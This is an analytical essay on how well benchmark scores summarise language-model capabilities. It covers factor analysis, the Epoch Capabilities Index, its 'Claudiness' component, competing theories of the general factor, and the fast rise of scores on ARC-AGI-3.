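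Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also report one general factor, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models tasks from clinical psychology that the usual benchmarks leave out. In one, the model searches for tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it has ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text contained no new information. The new tasks correlated positively with the standard benchmarks, but a factor analysis of the standard benchmarks alone would not have revealed this kind of weakness.

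### Economic benchmarks fail one test and pass another

The most careful of these studies is Zhu's. He asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something that academic tests do not, and he wrote down his hypotheses and pass marks before he looked at the data. (By his own file records, he saved the plan 59 minutes before downloading the scores. He deposited it publicly only later.)

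His data come from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all the models itself with the same harness, the software used to run a model in a test. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard had enough scores for 421 configurations on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks are economic: GDPval, in which judges compare professional work products; Terminal-Bench, in which models complete tasks by typing commands; and two tests in which models serve simulated customers according to company rules. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results are based on those.

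All pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis kept one factor, because the first eigenvalue (9.53) was above its cut-off (1.79) and the second (0.91) was below its cut-off (1.57). A single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure the first one's share. That share was 74.5%, well above his threshold of 50%.

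Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that first factor (R² = 0.505). Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. Zhu had set the pass mark at a 15-point drop and so recorded a failure. The near miss matters less than the uncertainty, which ranged from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, as the plan had specified, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu also discloses that the pass mark came from a misreading of Kearns. Release date probably accounts for some of the factor's dominance, but these data cannot establish how much.

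Newer models really are more capable, so subtracting the upward trend over time removes real ability along with anything that merely happened to improve over the same period. The adjustment leaves a comparison between models of the same age, which is more useful for deciding whether abilities are tied together, because a shared upward trend can no longer produce the correlation.

Parallel analysis again kept a single factor after the date adjustment, so under the rule in Zhu's plan, the economic benchmarks do not form a separate factor. In the three-factor version, they load on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a test of factual knowledge also loads 0.69 on that factor, more than either customer-service test, so the label "economic" would fit it only loosely.

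Zhu then hid one economic benchmark, summarised the other eleven, and tried to predict the hidden scores from the summary. He tried two summaries, the plain average of the eleven scores and a model's level on each of three factors. He fitted the prediction formula on four fifths of the configurations and measured its errors on the held-out fifth, repeating this until every configuration had been in the held-out fifth. He recalculated the factors each time so that the configurations he was predicting could not influence them.

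The average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors reduced Zhu's measure of error, the mean squared error on standardised scores, by 0.037 (ΔMSE; 95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 of a standard deviation. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, and the result held when Zhu used one row per model.

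### How both results can be true

Parallel analysis counts a pattern as a factor only if it is larger than almost anything chance would produce in a table of the same size. That standard is hard for a second factor to meet in a table with 96 rows and 12 columns. A smaller pattern can still improve predictions if it is real and related to the hidden score, and the errors on 96 configurations are enough to detect a small improvement.

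The invented table shows this on a small scale. Parallel analysis kept one factor, but coding alone predicts the office-work scores better than the average of coding, algebra and science does, accounting for 56% of their variation rather than 42%. Algebra and science are less related to office work, so including them weakens the prediction. The second dimension is therefore useful, even though the table is too small to prove that it exists.

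Zhu's predictive test indicates that the whole collection of benchmarks has more than one dimension, but it doesn't show that paid work is a separate class. When he hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the eleven he used for prediction. He also ran the test on the eight non-economic benchmarks, where the average gain was slightly larger, at 0.048. Hiding all four economic benchmarks together would have been a sharper test, as Zhu says, but he didn't run it.

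A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on the prediction method. The gain of 0.037 comes from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. The elastic net, a similar method, gave a gain of 0.036. Zhu also tried two methods built from decision trees, which sort models into groups by yes-or-no questions (such as whether a factor score is above some level) and predict the average of each group. With these, the three factors did worse than the plain average, by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other.

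Zhu's explanation is that trees need more data. They predicted the economic benchmarks less accurately than ridge regression even from the plain average, and three inputs gave them more chances to fit noise. This is plausible, since each formula had fewer than 80 configurations to learn from. But the plan did not specify which method's result would count, and Zhu chose ridge regression because it had the lowest errors. Two closely related methods agreed, but that adds little evidence. The case for extra dimensions is therefore decent but not conclusive, and any extra dimensions account for a small part of the differences between models.

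The larger figure in this study is more useful than the smaller one for gauging a dangerous ability from ordinary scores. A plain average of other benchmarks predicted about three quarters of the variation in scores even on tasks very unlike exams, such as serving bank customers. The date trend contributes to that result because the 96 configurations include both old and new models. Zhu did not repeat the prediction test on date-adjusted scores, so it is unclear how well the average would distinguish two models released in the same month.

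### Abilities that no model has

All of these methods rely on differences between models. Suppose the invented table had a fifth test on which all eight models scored 0. Its standard deviation would be zero, so the analyst could not standardise it and would have to drop it. The analyst then could not tell from the correlations whether the missing ability goes with the common factor. The same happens when all models have an ability to the same degree. Candidates need eyesight to read a written exam, for example, but if they all see equally well, a factor analysis of their scores will not find a factor for eyesight.

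A single factor can therefore dominate past models' scores however many other abilities those models all lack. In the earlier example with two abilities, if every model had the same θ₂, a factor analysis would correctly find θ₁ but would not show that the blocked task needed another ability.

Tests that only a few models can do cause the opposite problem, because they may look like a separate ability when they are merely hard. In Zhu's data, most configurations scored near zero on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and a few scored much higher. In the date-adjusted version with three factors, CritPt had almost a factor to itself, with a loading of 0.99. Research physics may take a distinct ability, but the test's difficulty could also explain this result. A very hard test separates only the best models and an easy one separates only the weakest, so the two will correlate imperfectly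 even if one ability drives both. Kearns found a similar third factor, which appeared mainly in the largest models and loaded on puzzles with many steps. He regards it as a distinct capability, but difficulty could account for it too.

Kearns also carried out something close to a direct test of prediction beyond the sample. For each of his 19 subtasks he fitted formulas to the lowest four fifths of the scores and used them to predict the top fifth, which is roughly the position of a forecaster who knows only weaker models. When he predicted from size alone, the average squared error doubled, from 1.7 to 3.6 on his transformed scale. His own method, which estimates several abilities from the other 18 subtasks, did much better, going from 0.86 to 1.16. (Its lead over the method of Ruan and colleagues, at 1.47, was within the range of chance.)

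The errors behind these averages varied widely between subtasks. On 13 of the 19, Kearns's method made smaller errors on the top scores than on the weaker scores it was fitted to. On Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, the error on the top scores was ten times larger, although the method had fitted the weaker scores better there than on most subtasks. A forecaster with only the weaker scores would have had no reason to trust that prediction less than the others.

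In that experiment, the weaker models had at least attempted the task, with varying success. There is no such variation for a dangerous ability that no model has shown in any degree, so its loading on the common factor is unknown, and collecting more scores on other tests won't reveal it. Researchers can estimate the loading only when some models begin to succeed at the task, or at an easier version of it, while others still fail.

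## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, which is why Zhu based his main results on only 96 of his 421 configurations. No complete table exists for models spanning several years. Few people bother to run FrontierMath on a model from 2020, which would score zero, or WinoGrande on a model from 2026, which would get nearly everything right. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for tables like this, where most cells are empty. It is a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Epoch AI describes the method as stitching benchmarks together wherever some models have taken more than one of them.

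### Linking tests through shared models

The index applies the item response curve to whole benchmarks, with C for capability in place of θ, D for difficulty in place of b, and α for the slope:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Suppose four models have these invented scores:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not taken |
| Q | 88% | 12% |
| R | 95% | 27% |
| S | not taken | 73% |

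If we set the easy test's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, P's 50% means a capability of 0, Q's 88% means 2 and R's 95% means 3. Q and R also took the hard test. For Q to score 12% there, α(2 − D) must equal −2, and for R to score 27%, α(3 − D) must equal −1. Solving the two equations gives the hard test a slope α of 1 and a difficulty D of 4. S scored 73% on the hard test, which means its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 5. P and S took no test in common, but the fit places them 5 units apart on the same scale. It also predicts that P would score about 2% on the hard test and S about 99% on the easy one.

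S's position depends heavily on Q and R. If R had scored 50% on the hard test instead of 27%, the slope would be 2 and the difficulty 3, so S's capability would be only 3.5, even with the same score for S.

Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores that filled about a fifth of the table. No set of values fits real scores exactly, so a computer searches for the values that minimize the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The estimated capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line over time. The method did not build in this trend, because the fit uses no data on release dates or computing power. Oddly, a benchmark of 16,000 questions counts as a single score, so splitting it into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without adding information.

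The published index uses numbers that are easier to read. According to the website Globaia, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Existing scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI refits the index.

In Globaia's copy of the data, GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Models without such training gained 6 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to the November record was 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. One new record isn't enough to establish a steeper trend, though Anthropic's own version of the index, which covers unreleased models, also shows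 a faster recent rise.

### How much one number captures

If abilities were unrelated, a single number could not reproduce the scores used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those implied by its index value. On average, the index accounted for 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25.

Rank correlations, which don't assume any curve, give a similar result. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch AI's description of the analysis swaps these two figures. Its summary says that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them, which makes sense only if 0.79 is the figure within categories.) Being in the same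 category therefore makes surprisingly little difference to how strongly two tests correlate.

Some of these correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks, and with five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Wide date ranges, which Epoch AI warns about, also inflate the figures. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its results are more likely to diverge from those of other tests than a data series that runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The 0.73 figure combines correlations from narrow and wide date ranges, and it would probably be lower after adjusting for date.

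The longer series, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is a better check on the index. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which here means how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from the index, and kept the rest for validation. The index accounted for 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75% by itself, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

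The index predicts performance on METR's tasks, which were not used to build it, and usually does so better than a single benchmark would. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to gauge a dangerous ability from ordinary benchmark scores. But METR's tasks were mostly software work, which many of the 38 benchmarks also test, and newer models tend to score higher on both the index and METR's tasks.

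### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index to see what the single number leaves out. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled each gap from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more orderly than a complete table would. The first component captured about half of the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly even, so it resembles the index. Among the benchmarks that mattered most, the weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

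The second component was of borderline size in a parallel analysis, but it is interpretable. It gives positive weights to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, doing office work in a simulated company and building factories in a video game. It gives negative weights to video comprehension, predicting where a ball will roll, and research-level mathematics. A colleague to whom the analyst showed this list recognised it at once as Claude, and Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

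The prediction errors in the paper by Ho and colleagues show the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of identifying where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The two analyses use nearly the same data, so this is not independent confirmation. Both also cover models only up to late 2025, and the pattern may not hold for later models if companies change their priorities.

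The second component is named after Anthropic's Claude models, which would be odd for a basic ability. Agent tasks and mathematics need not fundamentally conflict. Anthropic wanted good coding agents and, on Epoch AI's reading, seems to have given Claude this profile on purpose. If a developer's priorities can produce the second component, they might also have produced the first.

### Deep and contingent worlds

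Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could explain this puzzle, a "deep" one where a single ability drives every score and a "contingent" one where developers build each ability separately.

Both have happened in AI. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict text from the web overtook specialised systems on one language task after another, which looked much more like the deep world.

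Scores alone cannot show whether the factor they share is an ability or money. In a contingent world with ten unrelated abilities, each developer might divide its budget equally among them. Budgets differ a lot between models, because some developers are richer and all of them spend more every year. A model's score on each test is its budget plus some luck specific to that ability. If budgets have three times the variance of the luck, any two tests correlate at 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. In the formula z = λf + e from factor analysis, f is money in this world and an ability in the deep world, but the formula, the loadings and the correlations can be exactly the same in both.

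The deep and contingent worlds would produce different results if developers stopped improving everything at once. The cleanest test is to train an existing model further on one skill only, then measure skills that the new training did not touch. Those skills should also improve in a deep world, but stay the same in a contingent one. Developers are well placed to run this experiment on their best models. Outsiders can run it on smaller models whose weights are public, though the answer may differ for large ones.

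Epoch AI itself suggests a benchmark of something unusual that models have not trained for. This needs no retraining, but it is hard to know what models saw in training. There is also a selection problem, because people pay attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the unusual tests that become famous will tend to be those that suggest a separate ability. One possible candidate is EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a model learns from experience. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that AI struggles with it. Low scores alone are consistent with either a shared factor or a separate ability, so it is more useful to check whether the models that do slightly better on it also have higher index values.

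Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's effort on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since they would have little reason to pay for practice material for each industry separately if one ability drove performance in all of them. But the spending is ambiguous too, because a developer might buy accounting exercises either to improve the model's accounting or because varied exercises improve the model in general.

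Progress need not be slow in a contingent world. Developers have had the money to improve on every benchmark at once, and they can continue while AI revenue and investment keep growing. But in a contingent world they must pay for each gain on each benchmark, so a developer that runs short of money must choose which abilities to neglect.

### Spearman, Thomson and mutualism

Psychologists have had a version of this argument for more than a century. Spearman proposed that a single cause, general intelligence, explains why people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated (the "positive manifold"). This is essentially the deep world.

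Godfrey Thomson replied to Spearman in 1916 that test scores could correlate without a single general cause. He later described the mind as having many small elements, or "bonds", and each test as using a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 independent bonds of equal importance and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 36 bonds, and their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. A factor analysis of many such tests would find one strong general factor with loadings of about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6), even though the mind in this example has no general factor. Thomson also made artificial scores with dice and showed that they had the pattern Spearman took as proof of a general factor.

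Thomson's account differs from Epoch AI's contingent world in a way that matters for forecasts. Thomson attributes correlations between tests to shared ingredients, but in a contingent world two tests with no ingredient in common still correlate if the same developer paid to improve performance on both. Thomson's account is quite plausible for language models. Preparing a tax return and repairing software both require careful reading, arithmetic and keeping track of a long document. If the account is right, a dangerous task would become easier to the extent that ordinary work uses the same ingredients, even if nobody trained for it. Any ingredient that only the dangerous task needs would lag behind.

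In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, adapting equations that ecologists use for species that help each other to grow. Abilities start out unrelated, but each one makes it easier to develop the others, as a larger vocabulary helps a child to follow a lesson in arithmetic. With two abilities, the levels at which growth stops are

x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M·x₁

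where K₁ and K₂ are the levels each ability would reach alone and M is the strength of the help. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated across people and equally variable, x₁ and x₂ correlate at 2M/(1 + M²). With M = 0.5, this is 0.8. With M = 0.2, it is 0.38, and with no help it is zero.

In this model, growth produces the correlation, so the correlation should strengthen as abilities develop. Krakauer found the opposite in language models, where the first component's share fell between 2023 and 2024. But he compared models of different generations, and the theory is about growth within one mind, so his results hardly refute it.

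All three theories can produce the same table of correlations, so a better factor analysis would not show which is correct. They make different predictions about interventions, such as extra training in one skill. Under mutualism, that training should raise the other skills, provided that the model is still learning them. Under Thomson's theory, it should help only on tests that use some of the same bonds. Psychologists have trouble running such experiments on people, but AI developers can train copies of one model on different material and compare them.

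### A scale without a natural unit

Claims about the speed of progress depend on the scale's intervals. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the choice of curve determines those intervals.

In the worked example, Q, R and S scored 12%, 27% and 73% on the hard test. The S-shaped curve puts R 1 unit above Q, and S 2 units above R. If capability instead rose in proportion to the score, the gaps would be 15 and 46 percentage points. If the models came out a year apart, the second year's progress would be twice the first year's on the S-shaped curve and about three times on the proportional scale, with the same scores and the same ranking. According to the essay, other curves can fit benchmark data as well as Epoch AI's does, but this is a fairly minor problem because the broad shape of the graph hardly changes. Index values correlate at about 0.97 with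 the models' plain rank order.

The essay's main concern is that the benchmarks change along with the models, because designers build new tests to distinguish between the current models. The index can separate a change in the tests from a change in the models only by assuming that all benchmarks have the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, it can only rank the models.

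Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* makes the best-known claim about this acceleration, that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found the same break in their version of the index, where growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This was just short of the doubling they required to count it as a detection. In simulated data with no acceleration, their procedure still detected one 38% of the time.

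Reasoning models appeared later that year, which would explain a real acceleration. But many new benchmarks also appeared around then, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are especially good at. According to the essay, benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The single axis may therefore have come to give more weight to the strengths of the newest models.

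Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons also accelerated in 2024, by 40%. The essay replies that METR's task set also combines two kinds of task, very short software actions and longer projects, and that the trend bends near the point where one gives way to the other. A single benchmark that spans the whole period avoids this problem, and the one that Epoch AI checked, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. But that is only one benchmark, and the essay calls its own explanation far from conclusive. Reasoning models and the new tests arrived together, so the date of the bend doesn't show which of them explains it.

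The index can still show which of two models is stronger in general, but an equally defensible curve could change the predicted date for reaching a distant danger threshold.

### Four axes, or eighteen

The index works as well as it does partly because language models resemble one another, just as IQ works partly because human brains do. According to the essay, a single score would probably still be informative if people took the AI benchmarks or models took IQ tests, but much less so. For example, the ranking of people and models reverses between abstract puzzles and science questions.

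The 2026 four-axis version of the index covers both models and nine levels of human test-taker, from average people to committees of experts. A score on a benchmark depends on a weighted sum of four abilities, named for the kinds of benchmark most closely tied to them: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). Fitting a non-compensatory version, in which a task needs all its abilities at once, did not converge on a solution.

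When each known score was hidden in turn, the four-axis model predicted it much better than a single-axis model did, by about 1,000 points (give or take 33) on a measure of predictive accuracy. Some of that gain must come from the human test-takers, whom a single axis was bound to place badly, so it doesn't measure how much four axes help when comparing only AI models.

Separate axes also allow a separate human comparison and forecast for each ability, which a single index cannot provide. In August 2026, the best models were above every human level on scientific knowledge and about level with a skilled generalist on agentic tasks. On fluid intelligence, models were on trend to reach the domain-expert level in spring 2027 and the top-performer level in mid-2028.

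These dates are fragile, however. Only 6% of the table's cells contain scores, about six per test-taker. The statistical model produced a consistent set of axes only after its builders added assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family usually improves on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those four the best AI models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

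ADeLe (short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels"), introduced in a paper on general scales, uses 18 dimensions chosen in advance, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences, instead of looking for axes in the scores. Its designers rate how much of each dimension a question demands, then use a model's answers to estimate what level of demand it can handle. They compare the two profiles to predict whether the model will correctly answer a question it has never seen.

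The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models, none newer than early 2025. They measured how often a question the model solved had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 across models on new questions from familiar tasks, and were slightly lower, from 0.73 to 0.85, on tasks left out entirely.

The ECI cannot make such predictions. It uses only an average score for each benchmark, so it gives a model the same chance of correctly answering the easiest and hardest questions on a test, and it can't place a new benchmark until some models have taken it. ADeLe can rate a task before any model attempts it, which would be valuable for a dangerous task that no model has yet completed. The ADeLe Team also claims greater predictive power than the index in general, but reports no direct comparison. The index is still far easier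 to use for ranking many models over several years from public scores, since it doesn't need question-by-question results.

The ADeLe Team also used its demand ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those their questions demand. For nine benchmarks, including tests that claim to measure reasoning about time, the two sets of abilities did not overlap. An index built from mislabelled tests may still rank models well, but the tests' labels don't reliably show which abilities it covers. The ratings can also mislead, because if a task depends on an ability outside ADeLe's 18 dimensions, they would make the task look easier than it is.

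## ARC-AGI and other tests of abilities said to lie apart

A capability index can only summarise the abilities that its benchmarks measure. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that nearly all benchmarks miss the most important one. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* he starts from a point that Deep Blue illustrates well: engineers can buy skill at any fixed task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enough practice. A high score therefore shows skill. Intelligence, for Chollet, is how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. Leaving out some weights, his measure is

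intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge built into the system, and experience is its relevant practice. Suppose, in invented units, that two programs, each with priors of 10, reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 100. An ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. On this measure, the program that needed 10 units of practice scores 100/(10 + 10), or 5, and the one that needed 990 scores 100/(10 + 990), or 0.1.

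On this view, the common factor in leaderboard scores could be little more than accumulated practice. It could rise for years while the ability to learn something new from a few examples did not improve. This argument supports a separate class of abilities better than a list of things models can't do yet, because it explains why ordinary scores wouldn't show that the ability is missing. Chollet also built a test for that ability.

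### Coloured grids and games without rules

Each puzzle in the first two versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and colour every cell correctly. In one puzzle from the public training set, the first grids contain green lines on a black background. In the second grids, the space inside any closed loop is yellow, while shapes with a gap stay black inside.

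Stored knowledge helps little on ARC-AGI because each puzzle has its own rule and the final test puzzles are secret. The rules use only what psychologists call core knowledge, which small children have: objects, counting, simple geometry, and the idea that some things pursue goals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve every ARC-AGI-2 task.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. (ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the tests.)

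ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but is not told what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to guess the rules and the goal, and revise those guesses by trying things.

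The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. For each level, the score is (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%. Squaring makes middling scores look worse than they are. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score only 63%. The models of March 2026 scored under 1%, which squaring doesn't explain. ARC Prize planned to stop a model at five times the human count, and finishing every level at that limit would still earn 4%, so these models were failing most levels outright.

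### How quickly the scores rose

In May 2025, o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The best score reached 84.6% in February 2026, and OpenAI's own table listed 95.0% that September. Entrants in ARC Prize's annual contest, who must run their systems offline on limited hardware, were slower at first, reaching 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

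Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The last column of the table gives scores with a harness that uses the provider's own tools to manage the model's memory.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 (rescored in April) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
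| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 weakened the case that the benchmark tests a separate class of ability. That case had looked very strong two months earlier, in early July, when GPT-5.6 Sol had just failed at the benchmark's games, which ordinary people can play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the failure puzzled the company because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

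### One ability, special training or better software

One explanation is that ARC-AGI-3 tests the same general ability as other benchmarks, but at a higher level. This would fit with models having mastered the easier versions first. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a blog post from July, Alberto notes that Sol already scored above 90% on both older versions when it got 7.8% on the new one. He extended the line on the chart and guessed that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year, which was nearly right. The sudden rise in scores also fits this explanation if a small gain in general ability produces a large gain on the benchmark.

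ARC-AGI-3 scores track the Epoch Capabilities Index imperfectly. GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the index, Zvi reports in *AI #195*, but scores 11 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Still, that gap is much smaller than the 30 points GPT-6.2 Astra gains from a change of harness.

Developers may also have trained for the test. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025) describes models that used ARC's colour code correctly without being told it, which suggests that they had trained on ARC puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, the best evidence concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. ARC Prize credited its jump in score to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor,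 Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Practice on similar games would produce this pattern, though two games are a small sample.

Some narrow systems with little or no general ability do well on the older puzzles. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2, about twelve times o3's score. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13% on the same benchmark's public puzzles with a program that contains no neural network. Neither system could write a letter, so their scores, like Deep Blue's victory, are a poor guide to other abilities.

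The harness accounts for part of the rise too. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI says these two settings tripled Sol's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with the official 7.8%, a nearly fivefold rise. The two figures probably differ because OpenAI used the public games, where Zeng and colleagues give Sol's earlier score as 13.3%. If so, Sol had not beaten Opus 5, whose 30.16% came from hidden games.

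Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. This distinction is sound. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had designed by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Zeng and colleagues report 99% on the public games with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program. ARC Prize has not verified this result, and Zeng and colleagues used a second model to replay the games that went badly, then kept the better score. General settings give the model no hint about how to play and only preserve what it has already worked out.

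ARC Prize's results for Astra at different levels of reasoning effort support this. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98% and 100% at every level from medium up. This looks like the product form of item response theory, in which a task needs two abilities at once. By September Astra already had the reasoning ability, and weak memory was lowering its score.

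All three explanations are probably partly right, and each makes it unlikely that there is a separate ability that general models cannot acquire. The best score on hidden games with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81% in about eight months. Training on games of the same genre may explain the rise, but if so, developers could add the ability within a few months of deciding to.

Chollet's definition of intelligence still holds up if applied more strictly than in ARC-AGI-3, which counts the actions a model takes during the game but not the experience it gained in training. His formula includes that experience in the denominator. The winners of the 2025 contest used hundreds of thousands of computer-generated practice puzzles to reach 24%. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, argues that learning from little data is still an unsolved problem, leaving aside language models and systems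 with large amounts of practice material. His own small model, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, scores 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. So machines may still learn far less efficiently than people. This matters less for forecasting a dangerous ability than for defining intelligence, because a developer with enough computing power can make up for inefficient learning with more practice, as long as practice material exists.

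In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) show that models rank differently on ARC-AGI than on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They conclude that researchers should measure breadth of performance and stop looking for an underlying intelligence. The comparison is weak evidence, since votes also reward style and an agreeable tone. But Dhar and colleagues are right that a puzzle score needs some demonstrated link to useful work before anyone treats it as a milestone for that work.

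### Lasting memory and learning on the job

The next candidate is the ability to remember and learn from experience. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, reported no obvious progress on long-term memory and listed learning from experience among the main weaknesses of language models. It predicted that fixing such gaps would take further breakthroughs, each as important as the invention of reasoning models.

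*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI models in ten areas taken from a standard theory of human abilities, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5's scores ranged from 10 in both mathematics and reading and writing to 0 in storing new long-term memories, where GPT-4 also scored 0. GPT-5 scored 9 in general knowledge, 7 in on-the-spot reasoning and 4 in visual processing.

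Adding up the points assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, so a total of 57 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean a system is more than halfway to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total alone, comparing a system with a high total and no memory to a person with amnesia. Factor analysis would also have missed the gap in memory, since both models scored zero on it.

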